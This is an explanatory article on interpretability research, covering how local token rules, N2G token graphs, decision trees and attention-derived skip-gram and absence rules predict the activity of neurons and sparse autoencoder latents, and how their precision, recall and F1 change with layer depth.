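# Language-model units that local token rules cannot reproduce

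## What a local token rule is and how it is scored

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate quantities, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what they do. One of the plainer methods is to pick one quantity and look for a simple rule that predicts, from the last few words of the text, when it will be high. For example, a quantity that is high whenever, and only when, the current word is "weather" has an obvious rule. For many other quantities, researchers find no such rule, and it is hard to know what to conclude from that.

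### Units inside a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The attention part of a layer combines information from several positions, while the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position and carries information from layer to layer. Attention in these models cannot use later tokens, so the computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

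A neuron is one dimension of a feed-forward layer's hidden activations. In the OPT family of models, a neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so it adds nothing when its activation is zero (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023, *Neurons in Large Language Models*).

Neurons are awkward to explain, because a single one often fires for several unrelated reasons (researchers then call it polysemantic). Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a vector x from the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it computes

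z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vz + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the vectors b and c so that x̂ comes close to x while most entries of z stay at zero. Each entry of z is a latent (many papers say "feature"), and the matching column of V is its direction. Dictionaries can be huge: Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. A transcoder has much the same build and a different target, since it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input.

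Neurons, SAE latents and transcoder latents are all units, meaning single internal quantities that one can record and change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the literature already uses "feature" for both neurons and dictionary entries. Some evidence also supports grouping them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder latents closely match single neurons. In such a pair, the neuron's activation alone predicts where the latent fires, with a median AUC of at least 0.977 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

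A description of when a unit fires is, by itself, only a correlation. To test how the unit affects the model's output, experimenters mainly use ablation, which sets the unit to zero, or steering, which forces it high. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that an interpretation is scientifically useful only together with such a causal test.

### Rules over a short window

A surrogate is a simple program that predicts a unit's activation from the text alone. A local token rule is a surrogate that uses only the exact identities of the current token and a few before it. With a window of n tokens, its prediction at position t is some function f(xₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, xₜ). Token identities carry no information about similarity, so they don't indicate that "everyone" is closer to "everybody" than to "fish".

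A local token rule is worth trying first on a language model, crude as it sounds. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35 to 45 percent of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70 percent common token pairs. They attribute this to the training data, in which some short runs of tokens appear more than a million times as often as others. Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that act as token detectors. A neuron qualified only if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its firings and it fired at least 95 percent of the time when one of them appeared.

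The simplest local rule is a lookup table. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses two kinds as baselines. The token table stores the unit's highest activation on each token in the training examples and predicts that value whenever the token appears again. Because it ignores context, it predicts most of the unit's firings but also many that don't happen. The n-gram table (an n-gram is a run of n tokens) also stores the five preceding tokens and predicts a firing only when the whole run recurs. It seldom predicts a firing that doesn't happen, but it misses most of those that do.

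A token graph is meant to be something in between, and Foote and colleagues' own method, Neuron to Graph (N2G), builds one automatically. It starts from texts on which the unit is strongly active. In each text, it finds the token with the highest activation, removes everything else, and restores the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of what it was. It then replaces each remaining token with a padding token and measures the drop in activation. A token's importance is 1 minus the ratio of the activation without it to the activation with it. A second language model proposes substitutes for the important tokens, and N2G keeps the variants on which the unit still reaches half its earlier activation. Finally, it stores the remaining sequences in a trie, a branching structure read backwards from the firing token. Unimportant tokens become wildcards, each matching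 any one token. In *N2G*, an earlier version of the work, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) set the cut-off for importance at 0.75.

The remaining form is a shallow decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests such as whether the current token is "then" and whether the token two places back is "if". *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (2024) analyses a tree that applies such tests to a sliding window of the most recent words, but that tree predicts the next token rather than a unit's activity. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted trees to the neurons of a model of the board game Othello. Their trees tested facts about the board instead of tokens, with at most four tests in a row. Each path to a "firing" leaf is a set of conditions joined by AND, and the whole tree is those sets joined by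 OR.

### A worked example

Foote and colleagues mention a neuron in a small model that fires on "everyone" when "except" comes before it. (In their figure caption, it fires on "except", but the idea is the same.) A similar, invented unit is enough to show how scoring works. The rule predicts that the unit fires if the current token is "everyone" and one of the three tokens before it is "except". It ignores capitals and counts each word and punctuation mark as one token.

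A trie represents the rule with three paths: "except everyone", "except * everyone" and "except * * everyone", where * is a wildcard. A decision tree needs four tests, one for "everyone" and one for each position where "except" could appear. An n-gram table is a poor fit because it needs a separate entry for every word that could come in between.

| Sentence | Unit fires on | Rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
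| Except Tom, everyone left. | everyone | everyone |
| Except me, everyone had eaten. | everyone | everyone |
| Except for my two older sisters, everyone slept. | everyone | nothing |
| Except Ann, everybody sang. | everybody | nothing |
| The shop sold nothing except fish. Everyone complained. | nothing | Everyone |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. The rule predicts three firings, two of which are real, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real firings that the rule predicts, here two out of four, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.57 here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, precision of 1 with recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

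This scoring leaves out the tokens on which neither the unit nor the rule fires. The five sentences contain 39 tokens, and the unit does not fire on 35 of them. If every correct prediction counted, the rule would score 36 out of 39, or 92 percent, but a rule that never fires would score 90 percent. Real text is far more unbalanced, because a typical unit fires on very few tokens. When Foote and colleagues scored the non-firing tokens separately, their graphs got 0.99 or 1.0 in every layer, including the layers where they were poor at finding firings. The score for firings is therefore more useful. Correctly predicting that the unit will not fire does not raise this score, but a false alarm, like the one in the fish shop sentence, still lowers precision.

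Published scores also depend on what counts as firing and which texts are used for testing. Foote and colleagues set the firing threshold at half of the unit's highest recorded activation, Singh and colleagues set it at a tenth, and Voita and colleagues count anything above zero. For testing, Foote and colleagues took the 20 texts on which each neuron was most active, fitted the graph on ten and tested it on the other ten, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the graph predicts weaker firings in other texts.

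Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tested their rules on equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages. A balanced test like this overstates a rule's precision on running text if the unit rarely fires. For example, a rule might catch 80 percent of firings and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of tokens where the unit doesn't fire. On a hundred tokens of each kind, it makes 80 hits and one false alarm, so its precision is 0.99. On running text where the unit fires once in a thousand tokens, it makes about twelve false alarms for every hit, and its precision is 0.07.

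An explanation with low precision can misdescribe a unit and still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "fires on stop" covers those firings but also wrongly predicts that the unit fires on every other "stop". Even so, it got a high auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can tell from a written explanation alone where a unit fires. That version of the score depended heavily on recall.

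### How a unit escapes the rule

The two misses in the table have different causes. In the sentence about the sisters, the rule fails because "except" is seven tokens back, outside the window. The unit's reach, which is how far back its activation depends on the text, is longer than the window. Widening the window helps a little, but the rule then has to cover many more token sequences. A skip-gram rule handles the case directly, because it requires token B now and token A at any distance before it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on "then" after an earlier "If".

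In "Except Ann, everybody sang", the relevant word is within a local rule's range, but it isn't the word the rule matches. The obstacle is abstraction, the degree to which a unit responds to a category or meaning, whatever words express it. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a usable scale in *Semantic Regexes* after inspecting thousands of latents by hand. The lowest level is the symbol, an exact string such as "color". A lexeme also includes the word's other forms, such as "colors" and "coloring". A field covers a whole category, such as "red", "blue" and other colour words. Any of these can also require a context, so a unit for colour words in politics fires on "Green Party" but not on "green apple". A local rule can match symbols and list the forms of a word, but it can cover a field only by listing the members found in its training examples.

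Reach and abstraction are separate properties of a unit. A unit that fires on any colour word is fairly abstract but has a reach of one token, while the "If … then" latent has a long reach and is hardly abstract.

A unit also has an output role, which is its effect on the model's later predictions rather than what makes it fire. One of Voita and colleagues' token detectors fires on "weather" and its variants, and pushes the model towards "patterns" and "conditions" and away from "weather" itself. A lookup table would predict its firing almost perfectly but would not show that effect. A local rule does worse when a unit's firing positions have only the next word in common, because a window that ends at the current token never contains that word. Arora and colleagues list such a neuron, which fires before forms of the word "be", whatever the language.

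Finally, a unit may follow no pattern at all, or several unrelated ones at once.

### Three readings of a failed rule

A low F1 therefore has several possible explanations. The most appealing is that the unit is abstract, and researchers have used rule failure to search for interesting units. Dooms and Wilhelm tested the latents of one layer of GPT-2 small on the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. A minority of the latents responded to none of these n-grams, and the two researchers, judging by eye, thought those latents seemed more semantic. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons for similes through a comparison with token-based baselines, as they report in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023).

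The unit could also just be noise. Then its activations would match no description a person would recognise, and a more elaborate rule would only fit coincidences in the training text.

The rule may also be at fault, either because it is too weak or because it had too few examples. Ten texts per neuron is not many. Gao and colleagues used N2G because it takes little compute, and they say it captures only very simple patterns. Singh and colleagues concede that their four-test trees may miss a neuron that needs five conditions at once.

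A rule can also fail because it lacks the right inputs, however large it grows. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to distinguish this from a shortage of capacity by comparing single decision trees with random forests, which pool many trees. A single tree was enough for more than 70 percent of the latents. For another 13 to 20 percent, the hand-written list of facts about the board did not include what the latent tracked. The same problem occurs with some language-model units. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire if and only if the token's position in the text falls within certain ranges. This rule is simple, but no function of the last few tokens can express it.

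*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes a search for richer surrogates, in the form of short programs that imitate attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer). Some of these programs could replace the heads without changing the model's behaviour much.

If the rule was too weak, more examples or better inputs should raise its score. If the unit is abstract, it should keep firing when someone paraphrases the text. If the unit is noise, neither should happen, but in practice a unit that is noise looks much like one whose description nobody has thought of yet.

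## How the fit of local rules falls with layer

The main evidence on where local rules stop working in a language model comes from a 2023 experiment by Foote and colleagues. They used Neuron to Graph (N2G) to build a token graph for every neuron of a small transformer, then compared the graphs, layer by layer, with the token table and the n-gram table. The graphs fit neurons in the first layers fairly well and those in the last layers badly. Foote and colleagues concluded that later neurons behave in more complex ways and respond to more abstract concepts. The decline in fit is clear, but the results support only part of that conclusion.

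### Every neuron in a six-layer model

The model has six layers of 3,072 neurons each. Its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, which makes each neuron more likely to respond to only one thing. This makes the model a favourable case for N2G, and Foote and colleagues warn that ordinary models could be harder. The 20 top texts for each neuron, each 1,024 tokens long, came from a public collection called Neuroscope. Ten, chosen at random, were used for fitting and the other ten for testing.

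The table gives the average scores for each layer, counting from 0.

| Rule and score | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2G graph, precision | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| N2G graph, recall | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| N2G graph, F1 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Token table, precision | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
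| Token table, recall | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Token table, F1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| N-gram table, precision | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| N-gram table, recall | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| N-gram table, F1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

N2G has the best F1 in every layer, but its score drops with depth from 0.68 to 0.37, while the token table's drops from 0.53 to 0.27. In an earlier run on 50 random neurons per layer, Foote and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.74 to 0.42.

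These are averages, and some late neurons are as simple as early ones. Foote and colleagues searched the graphs for near-duplicates and found a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4 with identical graphs.

### More false alarms than misses

Foote and colleagues draw attention to the fall in recall. They suggest that ten texts were too few to show everything a later neuron responds to, and that a larger set might help. But precision falls much further than recall. Suppose layer 0 kept its precision of 0.67 and had only layer 5's recall. The F1 of those two averages would go from 0.75 to 0.67. If it kept its recall and had layer 5's precision instead, F1 would go down to 0.52. (These figures run a little higher than the published ones, which average the F1 of each neuron.)

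More texts would reduce the misses, but they can't remove false alarms. N2G builds its graph only from places where the neuron fires, and it predicts a firing whenever any stored path matches, so another text can add paths but never delete them. To remove a false alarm, the method would have to learn from places where the neuron doesn't fire, or use more of the context.

The token table shows the same problem more clearly. Even in layer 5 its recall is 0.81, so most firings in the test texts were on tokens that had already set the neuron off in the fitting texts. But its precision there is only 0.20. In about four in five of the places where it predicts a firing, the right token is present but something in the context is wrong, so the neuron doesn't fire.

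Some of that context falls outside a short window. The n-gram table predicts a firing only when a stored run of six tokens recurs, and the share of these predictions that are wrong rises steadily from 3 percent in layer 0 to 14 percent in layer 5. In each error, the neuron fired on the six tokens in the stored text but not on the same six in the new text, so no rule that uses only those tokens could be right both times. A few of these errors may be trivial, such as an activation just above the firing threshold in one text and just below it in the other. Still, the increase suggests that later neurons depend more on text further back.

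Foote and colleagues also measured this dependence directly. They took the token on which a neuron was most active, removed the preceding text bit by bit, and recorded how the activation changed as a curve they call an activation trajectory. Averaged over 100 neurons per layer, the curves are shallower in later layers, so neurons there typically need more preceding text to reach the same share of their full activation.

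The average curve is smooth, but a single neuron's activation usually jumps when an important token comes back into the text. One neuron in layer 4 responds to "category: reptiles" and also depends on the token "idae", which ends many scientific names of animal families, such as Gekkonidae for geckos. Its activation jumps wherever "idae" appears, at varying distances from the firing token. The drawing of the neuron's graph leaves out wildcards, so it shows "idae" without a fixed distance, which Foote and colleagues present as a success for the graph. However, the trie that makes the predictions keeps the wildcards, so it needs a separate path for every distance, while a skip-gram rule would need only one.

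The trajectories are good evidence that reach grows with depth. They don't show that abstraction grows too, since a neuron that fires only if the exact string "idae" appeared forty tokens earlier has a long reach but is barely abstract. For abstraction, Foote and colleagues rely mostly on looking at graphs. The earlier version of the study compares a typical graph from layer 0, where a few firing tokens need one simple preceding word or none, with a graph from layer 3, where the contexts are longer and more varied but all relate to software licences. The difference suggests that abstraction grows with depth, but the comparison covers only two neurons.

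N2G's procedure may also lower its precision in the later layers, because it stops restoring context once the activation is back to half its original value. This leaves out little of importance for a neuron with a steep trajectory, but when the trajectory is shallow, the missing half may depend on distant words that determine whether the neuron fires in another text. Nobody seems to have checked how much the scores depend on this cut-off.

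### What ten examples can cover

A rule made of exact tokens can fit even a very simple unit poorly if the unit responds to many different tokens. For example, "fires on a first name" would perfectly describe a neuron that fires on any of 500 equally common first names. But a rule built from examples containing only ten of those names would catch 2 percent of the firings, so its F1 would be 0.04 even with no false alarms.

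More generally, if N tokens are equally likely and the rule sees k random firings, its expected recall is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ

For 500 equally common names, 16 examples give a recall of about 3 percent, and reaching 90 percent takes about 1,150 examples. Real names are not equally common, which raises recall. If the second name is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on, ten random examples give an expected recall of about 23 percent, which is still very low for such a simple unit.

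N2G's search for substitute words doesn't solve this, because in the main version it only covers words before the firing token. N2G can learn that "excluding" works as well as "except", but it can't add a new name to the list of names on which the neuron fires. One layer 4 neuron that Foote and colleagues found fires on imports of common Python packages. A programmer would call that a simple pattern, but an exact-token rule has to cover it one package at a time.

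So a low F1 does not show that a unit is complex. But poor coverage of firing tokens explains little of the decline in the table. If later neurons typically responded to hundreds of equally common tokens, the token table's recall would have fallen sharply, and it only went from 0.89 to 0.81. Coverage of contexts may matter more. N2G's recall is 0.05 below the token table's in layer 0 and 0.13 below it in layer 5, as one would expect if the right token increasingly appeared in contexts that the graph did not cover.

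However, the high recall may be partly due to the choice of test texts, because the neuron is extremely active on all 20 passages. A neuron might fire hardest on a handful of names and more weakly on hundreds of others, and this test would never include the others. Foote and colleagues acknowledge that they left out weaker activations.

### Why the n-gram table improves

The n-gram table is the only rule whose recall rises with depth, from 0.13 to 0.16 over the first five layers and then to 0.26 in the last. Foote and colleagues think this is because later neurons depend on longer and more specific contexts. An early neuron may depend on only two tokens, and the four before those could be anything, so the six-token run stored in the table almost never recurs. If a neuron depends on all six tokens, the same run must appear each time it fires.

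That makes sense for some neurons, but it is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that later neurons respond to abstract concepts in many different contexts. Exact runs should recur less often for neurons like that. Both kinds of neuron could exist in the same layer, but then the averages are little help in determining which is more typical.

Another possible explanation, though it is conjecture, is that the 20 top texts for later neurons contain more near-copies of each other. People paste the same licence notices into thousands of files, and "category: reptiles" looks like part of a page template. If two copies of a passage fall on different sides of the random split, the n-gram table can match the second using what it stored from the first. This would also be consistent with the recall of N2G and of the token table, which also rises slightly between layers 4 and 5. If near-copies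 are the cause, the later layers' scores are too high and the real decline is steeper. Repeating the comparison without near-duplicate passages would test this.

### The same rules on SAE latents

A year later, Gao and colleagues applied an improved N2G to SAE latents in GPT-2 small. They trimmed text and used wildcards much as before, but also put a padding token in front of the text to check whether the latent depended on absolute position. They fitted each graph on up to 16 random nonzero activations and measured recall on another 16 such activations. Foote and colleagues used only the strongest activations, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

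One latent got a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Its sample texts include "pranks", "President Prankster" and headings that warn the reader about puns. It looks like a latent for joking around, and the graph captures part of it almost without error. An F1 of 0.71 might suggest a rule that is moderately wrong about everything, but this rule is right about one part of the latent's behaviour and silent about the rest. (Another latent had a precision of 0.06, for reasons that have more to do with noise than with meaning.)

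Gao and colleagues also found that the scores depend on how one trains the SAE. Their SAEs keep the k largest latents at each token and set all others to zero. N2G generally did best on SAEs with many latents in total and few active at a time. The top-k SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of basic ReLU SAEs, and their precision was less than a tenth lower. All of these SAEs describe layer 8 of the same model, so only the way of dividing that layer's computation into units changed.

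A better N2G score doesn't necessarily mean a better SAE, either. As the number of active latents increases, token patterns explain the latents less well, but over much of the range the SAEs improve on two other tests. One checks whether some single latent tracks a known property, such as sentiment or the language of the text. The other checks whether ablating a latent changes only a few output tokens.

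Dooms and Wilhelm changed the division into units more drastically. When they gave GPT-2 small single tokens without context, 76 percent of the latents in a public layer 8 SAE responded to at least one. They then trained SAEs with a lookup table that supplies a standard vector for the current token, so the latents don't have to. Fewer than 5 percent of the latents in these SAEs responded to any single token. In a blind rating of 20 latents per SAE, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), top-k SAEs averaged 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because so few latents were rated.

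Another weakness of F1 is that it treats every firing alike, whether or not it matters to the model. Gao and colleagues therefore tried a more demanding test. They replaced the real value of each latent with the value its graph predicts, turned the result back into a residual-stream vector, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on it. To put predictions and real values on the same scale, they multiplied each prediction s by E[sa]/E[s²], the multiplier that minimises the squared error, where a is the real value and E is an average over training tokens. GPT-2 predicted text better with these values than with a baseline that explains only pairs of tokens, and larger and sparser SAEs gave better results. So the graphs capture something the model uses beyond common word pairs, even though they miss many firings.

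Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens, which they think may be too short to bring out the most interesting behaviour of GPT-4. This limit favours local rules, because contexts this short cannot reveal that a latent depends on something 200 tokens back.

### Decision trees on a board game

Unlike N2G, decision trees learn from cases where a unit is inactive as well as those where it fires, and they can use any yes-or-no test, not only tests of token identity. The most thorough studies use models of the board game Othello, where each token is a move and a program can compute the exact board state.

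The fit of local rules can also improve with depth. Singh and colleagues studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a decision tree at most four tests deep explained more than 70 percent of the variance in activation. The best fits were in layers 5 and 6. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, had already found 610 neurons that fire when one of a few specific arrangements of pieces makes a particular move legal. Their descriptions of these neurons reached an F1 above 0.99 over 60,000 board positions. Most of the neurons were in the second half of the network, with hardly any in layers 0 to 2.

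The likely reason is that the tests were about the board. OthelloGPT receives only a list of moves and takes several layers to work out the board from them. A neuron in layer 5 can combine facts about the board that earlier layers have already computed, so a tree that is given the same facts can describe it simply. The same neuron would probably be far too complex for a rule that used only the last five moves.

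Singh and colleagues could also rule out a shortage of examples. They trained trees on between 60 and 30,000 games, and the number of well-explained neurons barely rose after 6,000. Nobody has published a similar comparison for N2G, which was run only with ten texts. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with trees, OthelloGPT still predicted legal moves accurately. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activation.

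Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposed a theory of how the feed-forward layers compute which pieces a move flips, then disproved it. He takes this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules.

Zhang found that the trend with depth depends on how well a tree must fit to count. He fitted trees to the transcoder latents of a model that plays on a smaller board, using about 700 possible tests that covered the move history as well as the board. The share of latents with a nearly perfect tree falls steeply with depth, while the share with a good tree falls until layer 3 and then recovers.

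| Layer | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 85% |
| 1 | 17% | 76% |
| 2 | 10% | 68% |
| 3 | 5% | 49% |
| 4 | 4% | 58% |
| 5 | 2% | 71% |

Zhang emphasises the first column because many of the trees behind the 71 percent are deep, and he doesn't think a person could make much sense of them. He also tested on equal numbers of firing and non-firing positions, which inflates precision. Still, the second column shows that late latents are far from random with respect to the game. How simple a unit looks also depends a great deal on the list of features a tree can test. For example, one latent in layer 1 fires near the end of the game, when there are at least 28 pieces on the board and fewer than three legal moves. That takes only two tests because Zhang's list includes counts of pieces and of legal moves, but a tree that could only test one square at a time would need far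 more.

### Written explanations and larger models

A written explanation doesn't have the coverage problem, because the words "first names" cover all 500 names. If missing tokens were the whole reason for the decline, written explanations should still fit well in later layers.

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and the great majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The method also worked poorly on larger models, and they suggest that later layers may be harder to explain. Part of the problem was that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and average scores rose with the ability of the model writing them. Explainer models have improved greatly since 2023, so the low scores are weak evidence of how many of these neurons a current model could explain.

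*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied N2G to SAEs built on two newer models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each latent in these SAEs describes a whole step of reasoning instead of a single token, and the study doesn't compare layers. Foote and colleagues expected the decline to become more pronounced as models grow, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the 2023 layer table on a larger language model.

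## Attention features that depend on distance, absence, counts and repetition

A unit can depend on text far outside a short window and still follow a simple rule. This dependence must pass through attention, so Friedman and colleagues looked for rules in the weights of the attention heads. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and worked out which combinations of earlier and current words make each latent fire. Some of the resulting rules are word patterns that involve hardly any abstraction but reach too far back for a local token rule to express.

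Latents are easier to explain here than whole heads because a head tends to have several unrelated roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), whose training method Friedman and colleagues followed, estimated that this is true of at least 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small.

### From attention weights to rules

At position t, a head computes a weighted average of what it reads at every position up to t:

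y(t) = Σᵢ a(t, i) W_V xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the residual-stream vector at position i, and the value matrix W_V determines what the head copies from it. The attention weights a(t, i) are positive and sum to 1. A latent trained on this output has encoder direction u and activation ReLU(y(t)ᵀu), apart from a constant that can act as a threshold.

The next step is to rewrite each xᵢ as a sum of latents from a second SAE, one trained on the residual stream. If input latent k has activation fₖ(i) and direction dₖ, then

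activation = ReLU( Σᵢ a(t, i) Σₖ fₖ(i) · value-score(k) )

value-score(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u

The value score measures how much input latent k raises or lowers the output latent when the head attends to a position where k is active.

The attention weights depend on the input latents as well. The head multiplies the current vector by a query matrix W_Q and every vector up to that point by a key matrix W_K. The dot product of the two results is the attention score s(t, i), and expanding both vectors into latents turns it into a sum over pairs:

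s(t, i) = Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼ(t) fₖ(i) · attn-score(j, k)

attn-score(j, k) = dⱼᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ

The attn-score measures how strongly latent j at the current position draws attention to a position where latent k is active. Finally, the softmax function turns scores into weights:

a(t, i) = exp s(t, i) / Σₘ exp s(t, m)

Because the weights sum to 1, any attention that one position gains, the others lose.

The signs and sizes of these two scores determine the rule. If k has a positive value score and j attends strongly to it, the output latent fires when k came earlier and j is present now. This is a skip-gram rule, written [k] … [j]. If j also attends strongly to another latent whose value score is low or negative, that latent suppresses the output, which makes an absence rule. When supporting and suppressing words compete, or when one word has to appear several times, the output depends on how often each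 word appears, which makes a counting rule.

In the first layer, each input vector corresponds to a single token, so these rules translate directly into words. In later layers, the slots hold latents, which may be abstract and need their own descriptions. Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that promotes "English" after a Canadian city and the word "speaks", except when the city is Montreal.

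The derivation is exact apart from the input SAE's error, but reading single rules off it requires assuming that the same input latent both attracts the attention and supplies the value. This assumption fails for an output latent that fires whenever the previous word is an adjective, because the head attends based on position, while what it copies depends on the kind of word.

### How well skip-gram rules fit

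The input SAE has 24,576 latents, which makes about 604 million possible pairs for each head. For each output latent, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attn-scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs once by the product of the two scores and once by how much the output latent's activation would change if the pair counted for slightly more, as estimated on a small set of texts. The final surrogate predicts that the output latent fires whenever any pair on the shortened list is present, at any distance.

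They tested 100 random latents from each of the model's 144 heads. According to the main text, for each latent they used 100 passages on which it was most active and 100 on which it was inactive, split into halves for fitting and testing. According to the appendix, they used 150 of each, split into thirds. Both versions leave about 50 passages of each kind for the final test.

Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the latents well. F1 was lower in higher layers, where latents also needed more rules. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules but had lower precision. However, a surrogate that predicted no firings got a precision of 1 by convention, which inflates precision for very short rule lists.

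The first-layer "If … then" latent is the simplest example of the method. One of its example sentences begins "If a funeral home is not moving the body". The key "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its attn-score with "then" is 0.132. This pair explains most of the examples, however many words separate the two. The weights also pair the key "Both" with what appear to be latents for positions 69 and 81. The test passages are only 64 tokens long, so a ranking based on weights alone can waste rules on combinations that never occur.

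A simple idea can also require a list of a hundred rules. Another first-layer latent fires in passages about cars. Its keys include "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and its queries include "cruise", "seat" and "sober". A person would say that it responds to driving, but the surrogate has to list each pair of words separately. Local rules have the same coverage problem with first names, except that they list single words instead of pairs.

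### Absence rules

Another first-layer latent usually fires at the end of a web address, on "com" after an earlier "://". It doesn't fire if the address is on Twitter. The scores show why:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attn-score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is close to zero, so the word suppresses the latent mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "://" has an unnormalized attention weight of 8 and all other words together have 2. If "://" contributes 1 per unit of normalized attention and the others contribute nothing, the total is 8/10 = 0.8. Adding a "twitter" with a weight of 10 lowers the total to 8/20 = 0.4, even if "twitter" itself contributes nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent would no longer activate.

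Friedman and colleagues searched the weights for such distractors. For each output latent, they took the strongest key and query, and checked whether that query gives more attention to another key whose value score is negative.

The paper reports different figures for the share of latents with a distractor. For the first layer, the share is over a quarter in the abstract and over a third in the introduction. The results section reports a majority, apparently across all layers. That is compatible with a minority in the first layer, because the appendix's layer-by-layer breakdown shows that the share grows with depth, but the two first-layer figures still differ. The definition also differs slightly, starting from the key with the highest value score in the results section and from the pair with the highest product of the two scores in the appendix.

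These shares describe what the weights make possible. In actual text, between 5 and 25 percent of the examples that match a skip-gram pattern also contain its distractor, and activations are lower on average in those examples. To check that the distractor causes the difference, Friedman and colleagues took matching texts for first-layer latents and put one to four copies of the distractor in front. Average activation fell further with each added copy. Any extra word takes a little attention, so adding neutral words instead would show how much of the drop comes from the distractor in particular.

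An absence rule is easy to write, because it only adds "and no 'twitter' so far" to a skip-gram rule. A decision tree could include this condition as one more test, but N2G can't, because it stores only the patterns on which a unit fires. Distractors several sentences back could also explain some of the n-gram table's false alarms in later layers, though nobody has checked.

### Why the strongest examples hide an absence

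Researchers usually interpret a unit by reading the texts that activate it most. Distractors lower the activation, so texts that contain them are left out. For the web-address latent, the remaining texts are all ordinary addresses, and "fires at the end of web addresses" fits every one.

Reading inactive texts at random helps very little, because after ReLU a suppressed address has the same zero activation as an unrelated text, such as a recipe. Suppose that one text in a thousand contains the pattern and that a tenth of those contain the distractor. The chance of finding a suppressed case among 50 random texts is then about 0.5 percent. The test of the skip-gram rules has the same problem. It uses the passages with the highest activations as positives and random passages as negatives, so it rarely includes a case in which ignoring the distractor would lower the rule's score. In their appendix,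 Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test favours recall over precision.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, measured the effect in image classifiers. They took the 100 images on which a unit was most active and pasted a small patch from another image into a corner of each. In the VGG19 network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. Patches chosen because they made the unit least active lowered the average to 0.94. Looking only at the top images would not have revealed these strongly suppressing patterns.

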